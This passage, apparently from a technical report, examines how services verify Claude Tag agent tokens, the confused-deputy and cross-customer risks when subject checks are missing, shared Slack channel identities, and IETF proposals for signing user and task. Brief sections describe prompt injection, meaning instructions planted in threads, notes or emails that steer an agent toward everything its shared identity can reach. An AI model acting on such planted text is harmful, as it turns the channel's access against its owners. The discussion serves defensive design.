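Anthropic runs Claude Tag, so it knows first-hand which organisation and agent a request came from. Once the gateway has verified the token, both identities are proven. The token has no claims about the person or the task, and no groups, roles or scopes. It therefore doesn't show whether the #travel agent may cancel trips or only list them. Marlow has to store those permissions itself, under the agent's subject.

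### The five checks

The gateway applies the same five checks that Larkspur applied to Fernhill's token:

1. Signature. The gateway verifies it with one of Anthropic's published keys and accepts only the ES256 algorithm. Anthropic changes its keys from time to time, so a gateway that meets an unknown key ID should fetch the current keys before refusing the token.
2. Issuer. The name must match exactly. Leaving out "/agents" or adding a slash at the end makes the gateway refuse every token.
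3. Audience. The token must be for this gateway's address.
4. Expiry. The gateway can allow up to 60 seconds for clocks that disagree, so a token may work for eleven minutes instead of ten.
5. Subject. The token must belong to one of Marlow's agents.

Anthropic uses one issuer for all Claude Tag customers, as GitHub does for build jobs, so the signature and issuer prove only that the token came from Anthropic. The audience doesn't identify the customer either, because it is "sts.amazonaws.com" in every token for AWS and the destination's address in every token for a gateway. A token can therefore pass the first four checks and still belong to another organisation. The receiving service can tell customers apart only by the subject, or by the tenant claim that repeats part of it.

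The subject check is also the one developers are most likely to miss. A standard library can verify a signature without any information about Marlow, and most libraries check the issuer and audience once a developer has configured the expected values. But Anthropic warns that "Libraries don't do this one for you," so developers have to write the subject check themselves.

### Four tokens at one gateway

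Suppose Marlow's gateway receives four tokens at 10:05, all with genuine Anthropic signatures. Brackwell is another Claude Tag customer with no connection to Marlow.

| Token | Subject | Audience | Expires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marlow's own agent | org_marlow, cagt_travel | gateway.marlow.example | 10:10 |
| Another customer's agent | org_brackwell, cagt_ops | gateway.marlow.example | 10:10 |
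| Another audience | org_marlow, cagt_travel | reports.marlow.example | 10:10 |
| Expired | org_marlow, cagt_travel | gateway.marlow.example | 09:55 |

The gateway's code could look like this, where "require" means that the gateway refuses the request if the condition is false:

```
identify(token):
    claims = verify_signature(token, anthropic_keys, "ES256")
    require claims.iss == "https://identity.anthropic.com/agents"
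    require "https://gateway.marlow.example" in claims.aud
    require now < claims.exp + 60 seconds
    require claims.sub in marlow_agents      # the subject check
    return claims.sub
```

Deleting the line with the subject check changes one result:

| Token | Without the subject check | With the subject check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marlow's own agent | Accepts | Accepts |
| Another customer's agent | Accepts | Refuses |
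| Another audience | Refuses | Refuses |
| Expired | Refuses | Refuses |

Without the check, the gateway would use Marlow's credentials to query the travel database on behalf of Brackwell's agent. The gateway would then be a confused deputy, and Marlow might not notice, because its own agents would work normally.

The subject check can't replace the others. The token for another audience belongs to Marlow's own agent, so it passes the subject check. If someone stole it from the reports service, only the audience check would stop them from using it at the gateway.

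The function returns the subject because, once it accepts a token, the gateway must still look up what that agent may do. In Anthropic's sample gateway, the configuration lists the services each subject may use, and the gateway refuses unlisted subjects by default.

### How another customer could name Marlow's systems

The second token would exist only if Brackwell registered Marlow's gateway with Anthropic as one of its own destinations. An administrator registers a gateway by typing its address and ticking a box to confirm that the gateway checks subjects. The console rejects some addresses, including IP addresses, names that work only inside a private network, and Anthropic's own hosts.

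Anthropic's *Troubleshoot federated cloud access* explains that the console also compares a new address with the organisation's existing connections. One address can't serve as both a gateway and an authorisation server, because someone who obtained a token from the gateway could exchange it at the server. Two authorisation servers can't share an audience, since a token for one would be valid at the other.

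The manual describes this comparison only within a single organisation. It doesn't mention any check on whether the organisation controls the domain or whether another customer has registered the same address. It seems to follow that Brackwell could register gateway.marlow.example and have its agent call Marlow's gateway with a valid token for the right audience. Brackwell wouldn't need to steal or even see the token, because Agent Proxy would attach it. Anthropic may have undocumented safeguards, but Marlow can't count on them, and the manual's emphasis on the subject check suggests that customers shouldn't.

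The exposure is easier to see with an AWS role. An administrator connects a role by entering its ARN, which isn't secret, and ticking a similar box. The documented reasons for refusing an ARN are that it is malformed, that it belongs to one of AWS's separate government or China clouds, or that the organisation has already connected it. Suppose Marlow's trust policy checks only the issuer and audience, and Brackwell enters the ARN of Marlow's role. Anthropic would present Brackwell's token to AWS, and AWS would issue credentials for Marlow's role. The manual doesn't describe this attack, but it says that only the subject condition limits the role to one organisation.

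Anthropic's *Connect an AWS role* gives the policy that customers should use. With Marlow's invented ID, it has two conditions:

| Claim | How AWS compares it | Required value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audience | Exact match | sts.amazonaws.com |
| Subject | Match with a wildcard for the agent's ID | wimse://identity.anthropic.com/org/org_marlow/agent/* |

The subject condition does the job of an external ID, but with better evidence, because Anthropic signs the subject.

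Anthropic's *Connect a Google Cloud identity* warns that without a condition on the token's claims, agents from any other Claude Tag organisation can authenticate to the customer's identity pool, the Google Cloud setting that admits outside identities. Google doesn't require such a condition. An agent that authenticates still can't access anything unless Marlow has granted permissions to identities in the pool. The danger is greatest if Marlow has granted permissions to the whole pool, which the manual tells customers never to do.

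The subject check is an authorisation server's only defence at this step, because Claude sends it just the token, with no client ID or password. Anthropic's *Connect an authorization server* describes the check as "what keeps other organizations out".

### Exact subjects or an organisation prefix

Marlow can write the subject check in two ways. The stricter version lists the full subject of every agent that may call. The looser one accepts any subject that begins with Marlow's prefix:

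```
wimse://identity.anthropic.com/org/org_marlow/agent/
```

Anthropic recommends exact subjects where practical and treats the prefix as the minimum. Requiring Anthropic's issuer and the tenant claim "org_marlow" has the same effect as the prefix. But an AWS trust policy can't use the tenant claim because it can test only the subject and audience.

The prefix has to include "/agent/" because the organisation's ID comes just before it. Organisation IDs can contain letters, digits, underscores and hyphens, but not slashes. A rule that stopped after "org_marlow" would also match a longer ID that began the same way:

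| Rule | Marlow's #travel agent | Marlow's #hackathon agent | An agent of org_marlow2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full subject of the #travel agent | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| Prefix ending in "org_marlow/agent/" | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |
| Prefix ending in "org_marlow" | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

The slash marks the end of the ID, so no other organisation can match. Without it, an accidental match would be unlikely, because real IDs look long and random, but still possible. A misplaced wildcard causes the same problem on AWS. For example, "org/*/agent/*" would admit every Claude Tag customer.

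A matching rule that is too strict is harmless. If an administrator tells AWS or Google Cloud to require that the subject exactly equal the prefix, nothing matches, because every real subject continues with an agent's ID. Marlow would notice at once, since its own agents couldn't sign in. A wildcard that is too broad is easier to miss because it causes no errors.

Exact subjects take more maintenance. The console doesn't display agents' IDs, so Marlow has to learn them from its logs. When someone deletes a Slack channel and creates it again, the new channel gets an agent with a new ID, and Marlow must update its list. But a forgotten rule is safe, because it doesn't apply to whoever next uses the channel's name, whereas with GitHub's older subjects it could.

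A gateway can use exact subjects from the start. The sample gateway refuses an unlisted agent and logs its full subject, which an administrator can then add to the list. On AWS, customers following the manual begin with the prefix, let the agent sign in once, and copy its subject from CloudTrail. Until the administrator replaces the prefix with that subject in the policy, the role accepts all of Marlow's agents.

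A gateway that checks only the prefix relies on Marlow's settings in the Claude console to keep unwanted channels out. Anthropic issues a token for the gateway only if the connection applies to the agent's channel. While the connection applies only to #travel, the #hackathon agent can't get a token. If an administrator later extends the connection to all of Slack, every channel's agent can get one, including agents in channels created later, and the gateway would accept them all.

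Marlow could combine the two methods. On Google Cloud, an organisation can use the prefix to admit all its agents to the pool while granting each permission to one named agent. A gateway could similarly accept any Marlow agent but give only the agent from #travel access to the travel database.

### The connection check

When an administrator registers a gateway, the Claude console offers to test whether the gateway performs the subject check. AWS advises vendors to run a similar test by trying to assume each customer role without an external ID.

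The gateway needs a route at its bare address that verifies the token, reports whether it accepts the subject and does nothing else. The console sends this route two empty requests, each with a different token. According to Anthropic, the gateway must answer them as follows:

| Test token | Required answer | Answer from a gateway with no subject check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid in every other way, but for an organisation that isn't Marlow | Refusal (status 401 or 403) | Success, so the test fails |
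| For Marlow's "Control subject", a test agent that Anthropic reserves | Success (any status from 200 to 299) | Success |

The first token reproduces the dangerous case, since only a check on the subject or tenant can reject it. The second is needed because a gateway that refused everything would pass the first test. If Marlow lists exact subjects, it has to include the Control subject but should give that subject no access to services. If the gateway answers either test wrongly, the console doesn't register it. The error message is the same for every failure, so the administrator has to find out which answer was wrong.

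An administrator can skip the test by entering a reason, for example if the gateway isn't reachable from the internet yet. The console then marks the gateway as "Skipped" and shows the reason, but Claude can still use the gateway.

If Brackwell tried to register Marlow's gateway, it would probably fail the test. To pass, the gateway would have to refuse an outsider's token and accept Brackwell's Control subject. Marlow's gateway would refuse Brackwell's Control subject if it checked subjects properly, and would accept the outsider's token if it didn't. This too is an inference from how the test works, and Anthropic doesn't present the test as protection against such a registration. As far as the manual shows, Brackwell could also skip the test.

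A gateway can also pass the test without verifying signatures or expiry times, because both test tokens have genuine signatures, the right audience and a valid expiry time. Anyone could forge a token for a gateway that reads the subject without verifying the signature. The two requests go only to the bare address, so they don't test whether the gateway performs the same check on the paths that Claude uses. Passing also doesn't establish that Marlow's own agents can get in. Anthropic notes that a gateway whose list contains only the Control subject passes and then refuses every real agent.

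The stored result may also be out of date. The console runs the test when the gateway is registered, and a developer could remove the subject check a month later. Entering the address again repeats the test but leaves the stored result unchanged. To record a new result, Marlow has to remove the gateway and connect it again.

Anthropic won't issue customers a test token, so Marlow needs another way to test the remaining checks. It could sign tokens with its own key and confirm that the gateway refuses them. The sample gateway also comes with tests that run offline.

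The other three connection types have no live test. For an authorisation server, the console skips the test automatically. For an AWS role, an administrator can paste the trust policy into the console's "Check trust policy" tool, which compares it with the format of Anthropic's tokens. The tool checks only the pasted text, so it would miss a later change in AWS. Google Cloud customers have to check their own settings.

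### Reused tokens and removed connections

Marlow's gateway can't reject a token because it has seen the ID before, although Anthropic does this when customers' programs sign in. Within a session, Claude uses one token for all its requests to the same gateway for about five minutes, so rejecting repeated IDs would block most of its traffic. Anthropic advises gateways to rely on the signature, audience, expiry and subject instead.

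As a result, the gateway can't tell from the ID whether a repeated token comes from Claude or from a thief, so it should never write the token to a log. Anthropic recommends logging only the subject and the decision.

An authorisation server sees each token only once, because Claude exchanges it for an access token and uses that from then on. The server can therefore refuse any token whose ID it has already seen.

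Nobody can revoke one of these tokens early. Anthropic publishes no list of cancelled tokens and has no service that a gateway could ask about one. If Marlow removes a connection in the console, some access can outlast it:

| Connection removed | Claude stops using it | What stays valid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gateway | At once | The token, for up to ten minutes after issue |
| AWS role | Within about a minute | AWS credentials, for up to an hour |
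| Google Cloud identity | Within about a minute | A Google credential, for as long as Google issued it |
| Authorisation server | Within about a minute | An access token, for as long as the server set |

The AWS row has the longest fixed time, but only Agent Proxy holds those credentials, and it has stopped using them. An administrator can also cancel the role's active sessions in AWS. The gateway's token expires sooner but has already left Anthropic's systems. Marlow can stop an agent immediately by deleting it from the gateway's own list. The gateway checks every request against that list, so the agent's next request fails even with a valid token.

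### Why the token stops at the gateway

Anthropic's *Connect a gateway* tells customers never to forward the token to the systems behind the gateway. The gateway has to remove the token and attach its own credential.

The manual gives no reason, but the problems with forwarded tokens in MCP suggest two possible reasons. The token is a bearer token, so a system behind the gateway, or anyone who could read that system's logs, could send it back to the gateway and impersonate the #travel agent. The token's audience is also the gateway, so a travel database that checked tokens properly would have to refuse it.

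Replacing the token makes the gateway a deputy like Hardy's compiler. The gateway holds Marlow's credentials for several internal systems and uses them for whichever agent is calling. The travel database receives only the gateway's credential, so it can't distinguish a request that began in #travel from one that began in #hackathon. If the gateway uses a single powerful credential for all its work, a mistake in its list of permissions could give one agent access to everything behind the gateway.

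Marlow can reduce this risk by giving the gateway a separate, narrower credential for each kind of work, such as one that can only read trips. The gateway could also obtain a new database token that names the agent, as in AgentCore's token exchange. The database could then apply its own rule for the #travel agent and record which agent made the request.

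## Who is behind a shared agent's request: Claude Tag in Slack channels

Marlow's gateway can verify that a request came from Claude's agent in #travel, but not who there asked for it. Anthropic's token has no claim about the person, and no documented claim identifies a single task. The token ID can't identify a task either, because Claude reuses tokens. If Dana asks for a list of trips at 10:00 and Bob asks for a cancellation in the same thread at 10:03, both requests can carry the same token.

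### One request, four people

Suppose #travel has four members. When they log in to the travel database themselves, they have different rights:

| Member | Rights in the travel database | May cancel Alice's trip 4471? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice, an engineer | View and change her own trips | Yes |
| Bob, an engineer | View and change his own trips | No |
| Dana, the travel manager | View and change all trips | Yes |
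| Priya, an accountant | View all trips, change none | No |

One of them asks Claude to cancel trip 4471. The gateway receives a valid token for the #travel agent, along with this request:

```
{ "action":       "cancel_trip",
  "trip":         4471,
  "requested_by": "alice",
  "purpose":      "client meeting moved" }
```

The token has the same subject no matter who asked. Claude wrote the name and the purpose after reading the thread, so both are unverified claims. The gateway can log both, but it can base its decision only on the agent. If it lets the #travel agent cancel trips, Bob and Priya can cancel Alice's. If it doesn't, Alice and Dana can't cancel trips through Claude either.

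A request may also come from more than one person. Anthropic lets anyone in the channel steer a running task by replying in its thread, so Dana might ask for next week's trips and Bob might add that 4471 should go. When Claude posts a message in another channel, a line under the message names whoever last addressed Claude in the thread as the person it is acting for. Even if Anthropic put that name in the token, the token wouldn't show the gateway whether Dana agreed with Bob.

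### Why the agent has its own identity

Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) argues that no single person's permissions would always be right for a shared channel, such as one where three engineers and a product manager are debugging a problem together. An administrator therefore sets up Claude's own account in each connected system, and everyone in the channel gets the same access.

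Agents also keep working after the person who asked has logged off. Claude can produce a report every Monday or respond when somebody changes code. If the Monday reports relied on Alice's credentials, the reports would stop when those credentials expired.

Anthropic is also concerned about personal credentials in a shared space. If Claude used Dana's Google account for everyone in #travel, Bob could ask it for her private documents. Anthropic argues that if Claude has a separate account, a channel "can never become a side door" to those documents.

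That holds only if the administrator connects the right account. According to Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag’s access model in Slack* (2026), connectors for services such as Google Drive reuse the sign-in of the administrator who set them up. An administrator who signs in with a personal account would share their own files with the channel. Anthropic tells administrators to create a dedicated account for Claude in each service.

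Tenable, a security firm, compares the arrangement to the service accounts that companies already use for deployment bots. Slack's own GitHub app instead uses each person's GitHub token and shows only what that person may see. A shared identity also restricts powerful users, because Dana can't use her own privileges through a channel's agent that lacks them. Curity, which sells identity software, endorses the separate identity in *AI Agent Access Control* but objects that the receiving service never receives the agent's and the user's identities together.

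### Channel membership as access control

Anthropic acknowledges that someone with no access to a code repository can have Claude read it if the channel's agent has access. In *7 Claude Tag Security Risks*, Borah (2026) calls this "authorization laundering" and classes it as a confused-deputy problem. In one of Borah's examples, a product manager who cannot roll back a software release directly has Claude do it. Borah works for Akto, which sells security products for agents.

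People join Slack channels to follow a discussion or because a colleague invites them, but if Claude is in the channel, joining can also let them use a repository or a customer database. In most workspaces anyone can join a public channel, so Anthropic warns that the channel's join policy effectively controls access to whatever an administrator grants Claude there.

An administrator can also use a name pattern, such as "inc-*" for incidents, to choose which channels get access. Anyone who can rename a channel to match the pattern can then give it that access. GitHub's older subjects have a similar weakness.

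Tenable found no link between the Slack user who tags Claude and that user's rights in the connected service. It reported this to Anthropic on 30 June. Anthropic explained the access model the same day, and two days later said that its product team would consider Tenable's feedback on the setup process. Tenable presents the missing link as part of the design that administrators have to understand, and reports no fix.

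Marlow can often work out who asked for the cancellation, but only after the trip has been cancelled. Borah notes that the connected system records only Claude's account, while Anthropic's log links each task to a requester, so an investigator has to match the two records. Enterprise customers that have enabled Anthropic's Compliance API can also read session transcripts.

### Do public channels share an identity?

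Anthropic's descriptions of these identities differ. In June, Anthropic wrote that each private channel has its own identity, while the public channels in a workspace share one. In its token reference, Anthropic states that an agent belongs to one Slack channel, with no exception for public channels. But it also writes there that a token includes a channel ID when Claude is acting in one channel "rather than a whole workspace", which suggests some tokens may cover more than one channel.

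Both statements could be true. In June, "identity" may have meant a set of accounts and permissions, which public channels could share while each had its own agent ID. Or Anthropic may have changed the design since then. The documentation doesn't explain the difference, but the token reference is probably more reliable because it describes what a gateway receives.

If #travel is public and public channels share a subject, a gateway that accepts the #travel agent's exact subject also accepts requests from every other public channel in the workspace. Marlow can check whether they share one by having Claude call the gateway from two public channels and comparing the subjects in the log. The gateway can also require #travel's Slack channel ID and refuse tokens without one. An AWS trust policy can't test the channel ID, so a private channel is safer for an AWS role.

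### When an intended grant is still a confused deputy

Suppose Bob asks Claude to read a repository that he can't access himself. Under Siu and colleagues' definition, Claude is a confused deputy, because it has permission to read the repository and Bob doesn't. Gallo's narrower test also depends on whether Bob had the right to bring about the access. He had that right if the administrator decided that everyone in the channel could read the repository through Claude. Borah's label seems wrong in that case, because someone with the authority to give Bob access chose to do so through Claude.

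Administrators' intentions are often less clear. Marlow's administrator might let the #travel agent change trips so that Dana can manage bookings, without thinking about Bob. If Bob then has Claude cancel 4471, the agent is a confused deputy because it is using authority meant for Dana's work. Its settings would look the same if the administrator had meant to include Bob. Tymshare's grant to its compiler likewise allowed more than the staff intended.

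An administrator may approve access for the four people in a channel, and a fifth may join the next month. The newcomer has permission only if Marlow treats a channel invitation as a grant of access, as Borah recommends. That policy makes sense only if the inviter knows what the agent can do. The Claude administrator may also lack the authority to override the repository's owners, who may have had good reason to exclude Bob.

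Planted instructions raise the same problem whatever the administrator intended. Girouard's *The Missing Principal in Your Slack Agent* describes a sample agent from Keycard, which sells access software. The agent reads up to 200 messages from a thread, and anyone in the channel could have written one to mislead it. Because the agent uses the credential of the person who asked, a planted instruction can reach only what that person may access. With a shared identity, it can reach everything the channel's agent may access.

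The misleading text may also come from outside the channel. Claude can save workspace notes from public channels and read them in private ones, so someone who isn't in #travel might influence the channel's agent through a note.

### Fetching an answer and seeing it

Suppose Dana asks Claude for next week's trips, and one of them is a visit to a company that Marlow might buy. Dana is allowed to see that trip, so the database should return it to her. But Claude posts the answer in #travel, where Bob can read it. Using Dana's credential wouldn't prevent this, because it shows only that Dana is allowed to read the data.

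Girouard therefore treats fetching an answer and disclosing it as separate decisions. Before posting, the software would have to check that every current member of the channel may see the data. If any member may not, it could send the answer privately to the person who asked. Keycard hasn't built a complete version of this check, and Girouard hasn't seen another vendor demonstrate one that works while people join and leave. Even with a working check, someone who joined #travel the next day could scroll back and read the answer.

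Mattermost's *Multiplayer Tool Calling* describes a different default for a shared channel. The agent's tools run with the identity of the person who asked, and only that person can approve a tool call. Other members can read the agent's response, but by default they can't see the tool's private results.

A shared identity can make it simpler to decide what an agent may disclose. Anthropic notes that an administrator can limit a channel's agent to what the channel's least-privileged member may access. Everyone in the channel is then allowed to see whatever Claude fetches. This suits a team whose members have similar rights. In #travel, however, Alice and Bob can each view only their own trips, so an agent limited this way could not show the channel any trips.

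### Narrower grants and fewer askers

Marlow could instead give Dana a private channel whose agent can change trips, and limit the #travel agent to timetables and the company's travel policy. The gateway can enforce this with the subject check it already does, if the two channels have different subjects.

For systems that Claude reaches without the gateway, an administrator can provide a read-only key or restrict the kinds of request that Claude can send. Anthropic cautions that these restrictions limit which operations Claude can perform but not which records it can perform them on. If Claude should see only certain folders, its account in the service must have access to only those folders. An instruction such as "only cancel trips for Dana" cannot replace such access limits, because Anthropic describes instructions as unenforced guidance.

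By default, the first credential an administrator adds for a service from the main connectors page works in every channel as soon as they save it. In a June post, Anthropic observed that the teams that got the most from Claude gave it generous access from the start and cut back later, because each connected system makes the others more useful. The same post suggests beginning with a few channels and extending access gradually. Borah recommends starting with read-only access and adding more only when there is evidence of need.

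Marlow can also limit who can give Claude instructions. By default, anyone in the channel can, and Pluto Security points out that they don't need a Claude account. According to Anthropic, a company can require an account in its organisation or, on the Enterprise plan, a role that includes Claude Tag. Every built-in role includes it, so a company that wants to exclude someone has to create a custom role. Claude may still read an excluded person's replies in a thread, but it treats them as background and doesn't act on them.

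A role either lets Bob use Claude Tag or blocks him everywhere Claude Tag works. A role can't let him ask for timetables while blocking him from asking for cancellations.

By default, Claude doesn't answer in channels that include Slack guests or that Marlow shares with another company. If an administrator allows Claude to answer in a shared channel, the other company's people can use any connectors attached directly to that channel.

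### Approving one action, or checking both permissions

In June, Anthropic announced two planned additions. Just-in-time credential grants would let a user approve one sensitive action without permanently widening the agent's access. An identity-aware overlay would let Claude act only if both the channel's settings and the requesting user's permissions allowed the action.

An approval is useful only if the software checks who gave it. At a Keycard staff meeting, a colleague clicked to approve an agent's attempt to delete an item in Linear, a project tracker. Keycard's software checked the colleague's own permissions and refused. Girouard explains that the framework behind that agent accepted approval from anyone who clicked. Without a further check, Bob could approve his own request to cancel Alice's trip.

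The gateway would also need proof of the approval, because Claude's report that Dana had clicked "yes" would be as unproven as the name in the request. Marlow could have the gateway hold each cancellation until Dana logs in to the travel system herself and confirms it.

If the #travel agent may cancel trips, the overlay would change two results:

| Who asks Claude to cancel 4471 | Channel access alone | Channel and user permission |
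| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice | Allowed | Allowed |
| Bob | Allowed | Refused |
| Dana | Allowed | Allowed |
| Priya | Allowed | Refused |

This check requires someone to match each Slack account with the right account in every connected system. A wrong match can give one person access to another's accounts. In an early version of Keycard's sample agent, the link for connecting an account contained an unsigned Slack user ID, so an attacker could have sent a colleague a link containing the attacker's own ID. Once the colleague logged in, the attacker would have gained the colleague's access, and the logs would have attributed the attacker's actions to the colleague.

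Individual permissions also take more work to maintain. Four people using three systems could need twelve grants, while a shared agent needs three. A scheduled report has no requester whose permissions can be checked. Girouard, whose company sells the individual approach, concedes that a shared channel agent should usually act under its own identity.

### What had shipped by December 2026

By early December, Anthropic's documentation did not describe either addition in the form planned in June. Anthropic still stated that what Claude can do in a channel "never changes based on who asked", whereas the overlay would make it depend on who asked.

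Anthropic's *Release notes* up to 12 November also mention neither feature. This is weaker evidence because the notes leave out a related feature that did ship. An entry for 5 November announces "additional access controls" for Enterprise customers but doesn't describe them.

A related feature lets Claude use a member's own connected accounts for that member's tasks in a channel. In September, Anthropic's *Personal connectors in channels* described it as available to a limited number of organisations. By December, according to Anthropic, every organisation on the Team plan had it, and Enterprise customers had extra controls over it. If Alice asks Claude to find a free slot in her calendar, Claude shows her a prompt only she can see. She can let Claude use her calendar and ask to review the result before it appears in the channel.

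If Alice doesn't ask to review everything, Claude screens results for sensitive content before posting them. The screening doesn't depend on whether the other members have the same access as Alice, so it is not the audience check Girouard describes.

This resembles a just-in-time grant because Alice gives permission when Claude needs it, but she is lending her own access for a task rather than approving a single sensitive action by the channel's agent. She can also save her answer for future tasks. Anthropic mentions "tool or permission" requests that guests can't approve, so channels have other approvals too, but it doesn't link them to the June plan.

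Personal connectors don't provide the overlay's check either, because they add a user's permissions to the channel's, whereas the overlay would require both the user and the channel to have permission. If the #travel agent may cancel trips, Bob can still use it to cancel 4471, even if his own account can't.

Even the overlay might not identify the requester to Marlow's gateway. If Anthropic checked Bob's permissions before sending a request, the gateway could still receive the same token as it does now and would have to rely on that check. To apply its own rule about Bob, the gateway would need a token that identified him.

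## Signing the user and the task: token proposals for agents

Several proposals would put signed evidence about the user in an agent's token, and some would add the task.

Suppose Priya, Marlow's accountant, tells an agent called payables to "pay invoice 118, at most 400 euros". Payables runs on Fernhill's platform and sends the request to the receiving service, Corbel, which Marlow uses for payments. Corbel's operators want to know whether Priya is behind the request, which agent sent it, and whether she approved this invoice and this limit.

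### The employer signs for the user

Marlow's staff log in to both Fernhill and Corbel through Marlow's identity provider, so Corbel already relies on that provider to identify Priya. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, extend this trust from logins to requests between applications. Developers also call the pattern Cross App Access. With Priya's invoice, it works as follows:

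1. Priya logs in to Fernhill, which receives a signed login token from Marlow's identity provider.
2. Fernhill asks the provider to exchange that token for a grant addressed to Corbel's authorisation server.
3. If its policy allows the connection, the provider signs the grant.
4. Corbel's authorisation server checks the grant and issues an access token of its own.
5. Fernhill uses the access token to call Corbel.

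The grant might contain these claims:

```
{ "iss":       "https://login.marlow.example",
  "sub":       "priya",
  "aud":       "https://auth.corbel.example",
  "client_id": "fernhill",
  "jti":       "c41e90",
  "iat":       1796464800,
  "exp":       1796465100,
  "authorization_details": [
    { "type":    "invoice_payment",
      "invoice": "118",
      "max_eur": "400" } ] }
```

The last claim is optional. It uses Rich Authorization Requests, a published OAuth extension that lets developers define exact fields instead of using an ordinary scope such as "payments.write".

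Corbel can verify that Marlow's provider identified Priya and approved Fernhill's access. It does not have to ask her for consent, because the provider's decision replaces that step. Corbel's authorisation server can still narrow the request or refuse it. It also has to copy the 400-euro limit into the access token, since the payment system behind it never receives the grant.

The invoice number and the limit are weaker evidence than Priya's name. Fernhill writes them in its request to the provider, and the draft's sequence has no step in which the provider shows them to Priya. The provider may therefore sign a limit that it knows only from Fernhill. Priya may also be absent, because providers may accept a refresh token in place of her login token, so Fernhill can get new grants after her login token has expired. An optional claim gives the time of her last login.

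Corbel can't identify the agent from this grant either. The client ID belongs to Fernhill's application, which may run many agents. A grant can include an actor claim, but Parecki and colleagues leave it to future extensions to define how the provider should check the actor.

They also recommend including the user's email address or Corbel's own ID for the user, so that Corbel can create an account for someone who has never logged in there. Using email is risky, as the Entra flaw showed, so Corbel should match accounts by email only if it trusts Marlow's provider for that address.

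The proposal is a working-group draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. The revision of 21 May 2026 was set to expire on 22 November. The general framework it builds on is closer to publication, and the IETF's steering group had approved it by June, according to the IETF's *OAuth Chaining/TxnTok Impl Status* (2026).

### One transaction inside one company

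Once Corbel accepts the request, several of its internal programs must process it, such as a fraud check, a ledger and a connection to the bank. If each program relies on whatever the previous one sends, an intruder in any of them can change the amount or the user. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a token that fixes these facts for the duration of one request.

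Corbel's public endpoint sends the access token and the request details to an internal token service, which returns a transaction token:

```
{ "aud":    "corbel.example",
  "txn":    "97a0-55c2",
  "sub":    "priya-4419",
  "scope":  "invoice.pay",
  "req_wl": "endpoint.corbel.example",
  "iat":    1796464800,
  "exp":    1796464920,
  "tctx":   { "invoice": "118", "max_eur": "400" },
  "rctx":   { "req_ip": "192.0.2.17" } }
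```

The scope states the transaction's purpose as narrowly as possible. The "tctx" claim holds details that must stay the same throughout the transaction, and "rctx" describes where the request came from. Each internal program checks the token's signature, expiry time and audience (here, Corbel's whole network) and passes the token on unchanged. The ledger can then compare a payment instruction with the token and refuse one to pay invoice 119. Tulshibagwale and colleagues leave that comparison to each company.

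The token should last minutes at most. A program can stop reuse within that time by refusing any transaction number it has already received, but several copies of the program may not share a record of those numbers.

A transaction token can't improve on the information that reached Corbel. If Fernhill sent the wrong limit, every internal program receives the wrong limit with a valid signature. The token is also invalid outside Corbel's network, so Fernhill can't use one to prove anything to Corbel.

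Even the user's name in a token may be unverified. When an internal program starts the work, for example to make a scheduled payment, it may have no incoming token to exchange. The draft lets such a program name the user in a token it has signed itself or in an unsigned data object. The token service must authenticate the program and decide whether to issue the token. But if the policy is loose, the service will sign a name that the program merely asserted. Microsoft Exchange could likewise name any user when it called Azure AD Graph. The "req_wl" claim at least records which program requested the token.

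Raut's *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (2026) extends the design to agents without adding a new kind of token. The April 2026 version on the IETF's website has an actor field for the agent and a principal field for the person or system that started its work. With both fields, Corbel's ledger could apply one rule to Priya and a stricter one to payables when it acts for her. If an agent works on its own initiative, the token may omit the principal field, and in another IETF version the agent is then the token's subject.

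By late August, the working group had reached consensus on the base draft, last revised on 30 July, and planned to submit it for approval in December 2026. The agent extension is an individual proposal, and its May revision was set to expire on 23 November.

### Signing a workflow step

*Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) proposes a token that identifies the agent and the step it is carrying out. Developers first register each agent with an identity provider. The registration includes a checksum, a short value computed from the agent's prompt template, tools and settings. Developers also register the workflows agents may follow.

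When payables wants to call Corbel, a library inside its process recomputes the checksum and requests a token for the current step. The provider compares the checksum with the registered one, confirms that the workflow allows the step, and signs an "intent token". Payables signs the request itself with a private key of its own, so a thief who has only the token can't use it. The central claim might look like this:

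```
"intent": {
  "workflow_id":   "supplier_payments",
  "workflow_step": "pay_invoice",
  "initiated_by":  "orchestrator",
  "executed_by":   "payables",
  "delegation_chain": ["orchestrator", "payables"],
  "execution_context": { "invoice": "118", "max_eur": "400" } }
```

"Intent" here means a registered workflow, which Goswami treats as representing what the user wants. A workflow registered last month can't contain the limit Priya set this morning. The execution context could hold the limit, but the software running the agent supplies that information. In Goswami's sample tokens, the subject is an application and the delegation chain starts with another agent, so the tokens don't identify a person.

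The checksum also doesn't cover everything the model reads. It covers the prompt template, but not the user input and earlier tool results that the application inserts into it. A hostile email can therefore change the completed prompt without affecting the checksum. Goswami acknowledges that such changes are hard to distinguish from legitimate ones, and that the proposed defence still needs testing in a range of real situations.

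The design also relies on the library to report its own checksum to show that nobody has altered it. An altered copy could presumably report the original value, unless the customer uses the optional hardware check. A service that hasn't adopted the design ignores the new claims and treats the token as an ordinary one.

To test the design, Goswami built an application that finds and patches vulnerable software packages. Only one of its four agents needed permission to change code on GitHub. Goswami describes reproducing twelve kinds of threat with ordinary OAuth tokens, then repeating them with intent tokens. He claims that the prototype blocked 100% of threat requests, but the paper doesn't give the number of requests or the result for each threat. Goswami defers the full results to a later journal article. Without those results, the test shows that the prototype can block attacks, but not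 how reliably.

Agentic JWT is a research proposal with a pending patent application. Goswami notes that it would need IETF standardisation and support from agent developers, identity providers and receiving services. Developers would have to re-register an agent each time they changed its prompt, tools or settings.

For Priya's invoice, the proposals compare as follows:

| | Identity assertion grant | Transaction token | Agentic JWT |
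| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who signs | Marlow's identity provider | Corbel's internal token service | An identity provider; the agent signs each request |
| The user is Priya | Proven by her login | As reliable as the token or name given to the token service | Absent from the sample tokens |
| The agent is payables | Only Fernhill's application is proven | Included only with the agent extension | Proven, if the library is genuine |
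| Invoice 118, at most €400 | Fernhill's word, if included | Fernhill's word, as Corbel's endpoint received it | The agent software's word, if included |
| Priya asked for this payment | Fernhill's word | Fernhill's word | Fernhill's word |

### An email that changes the task

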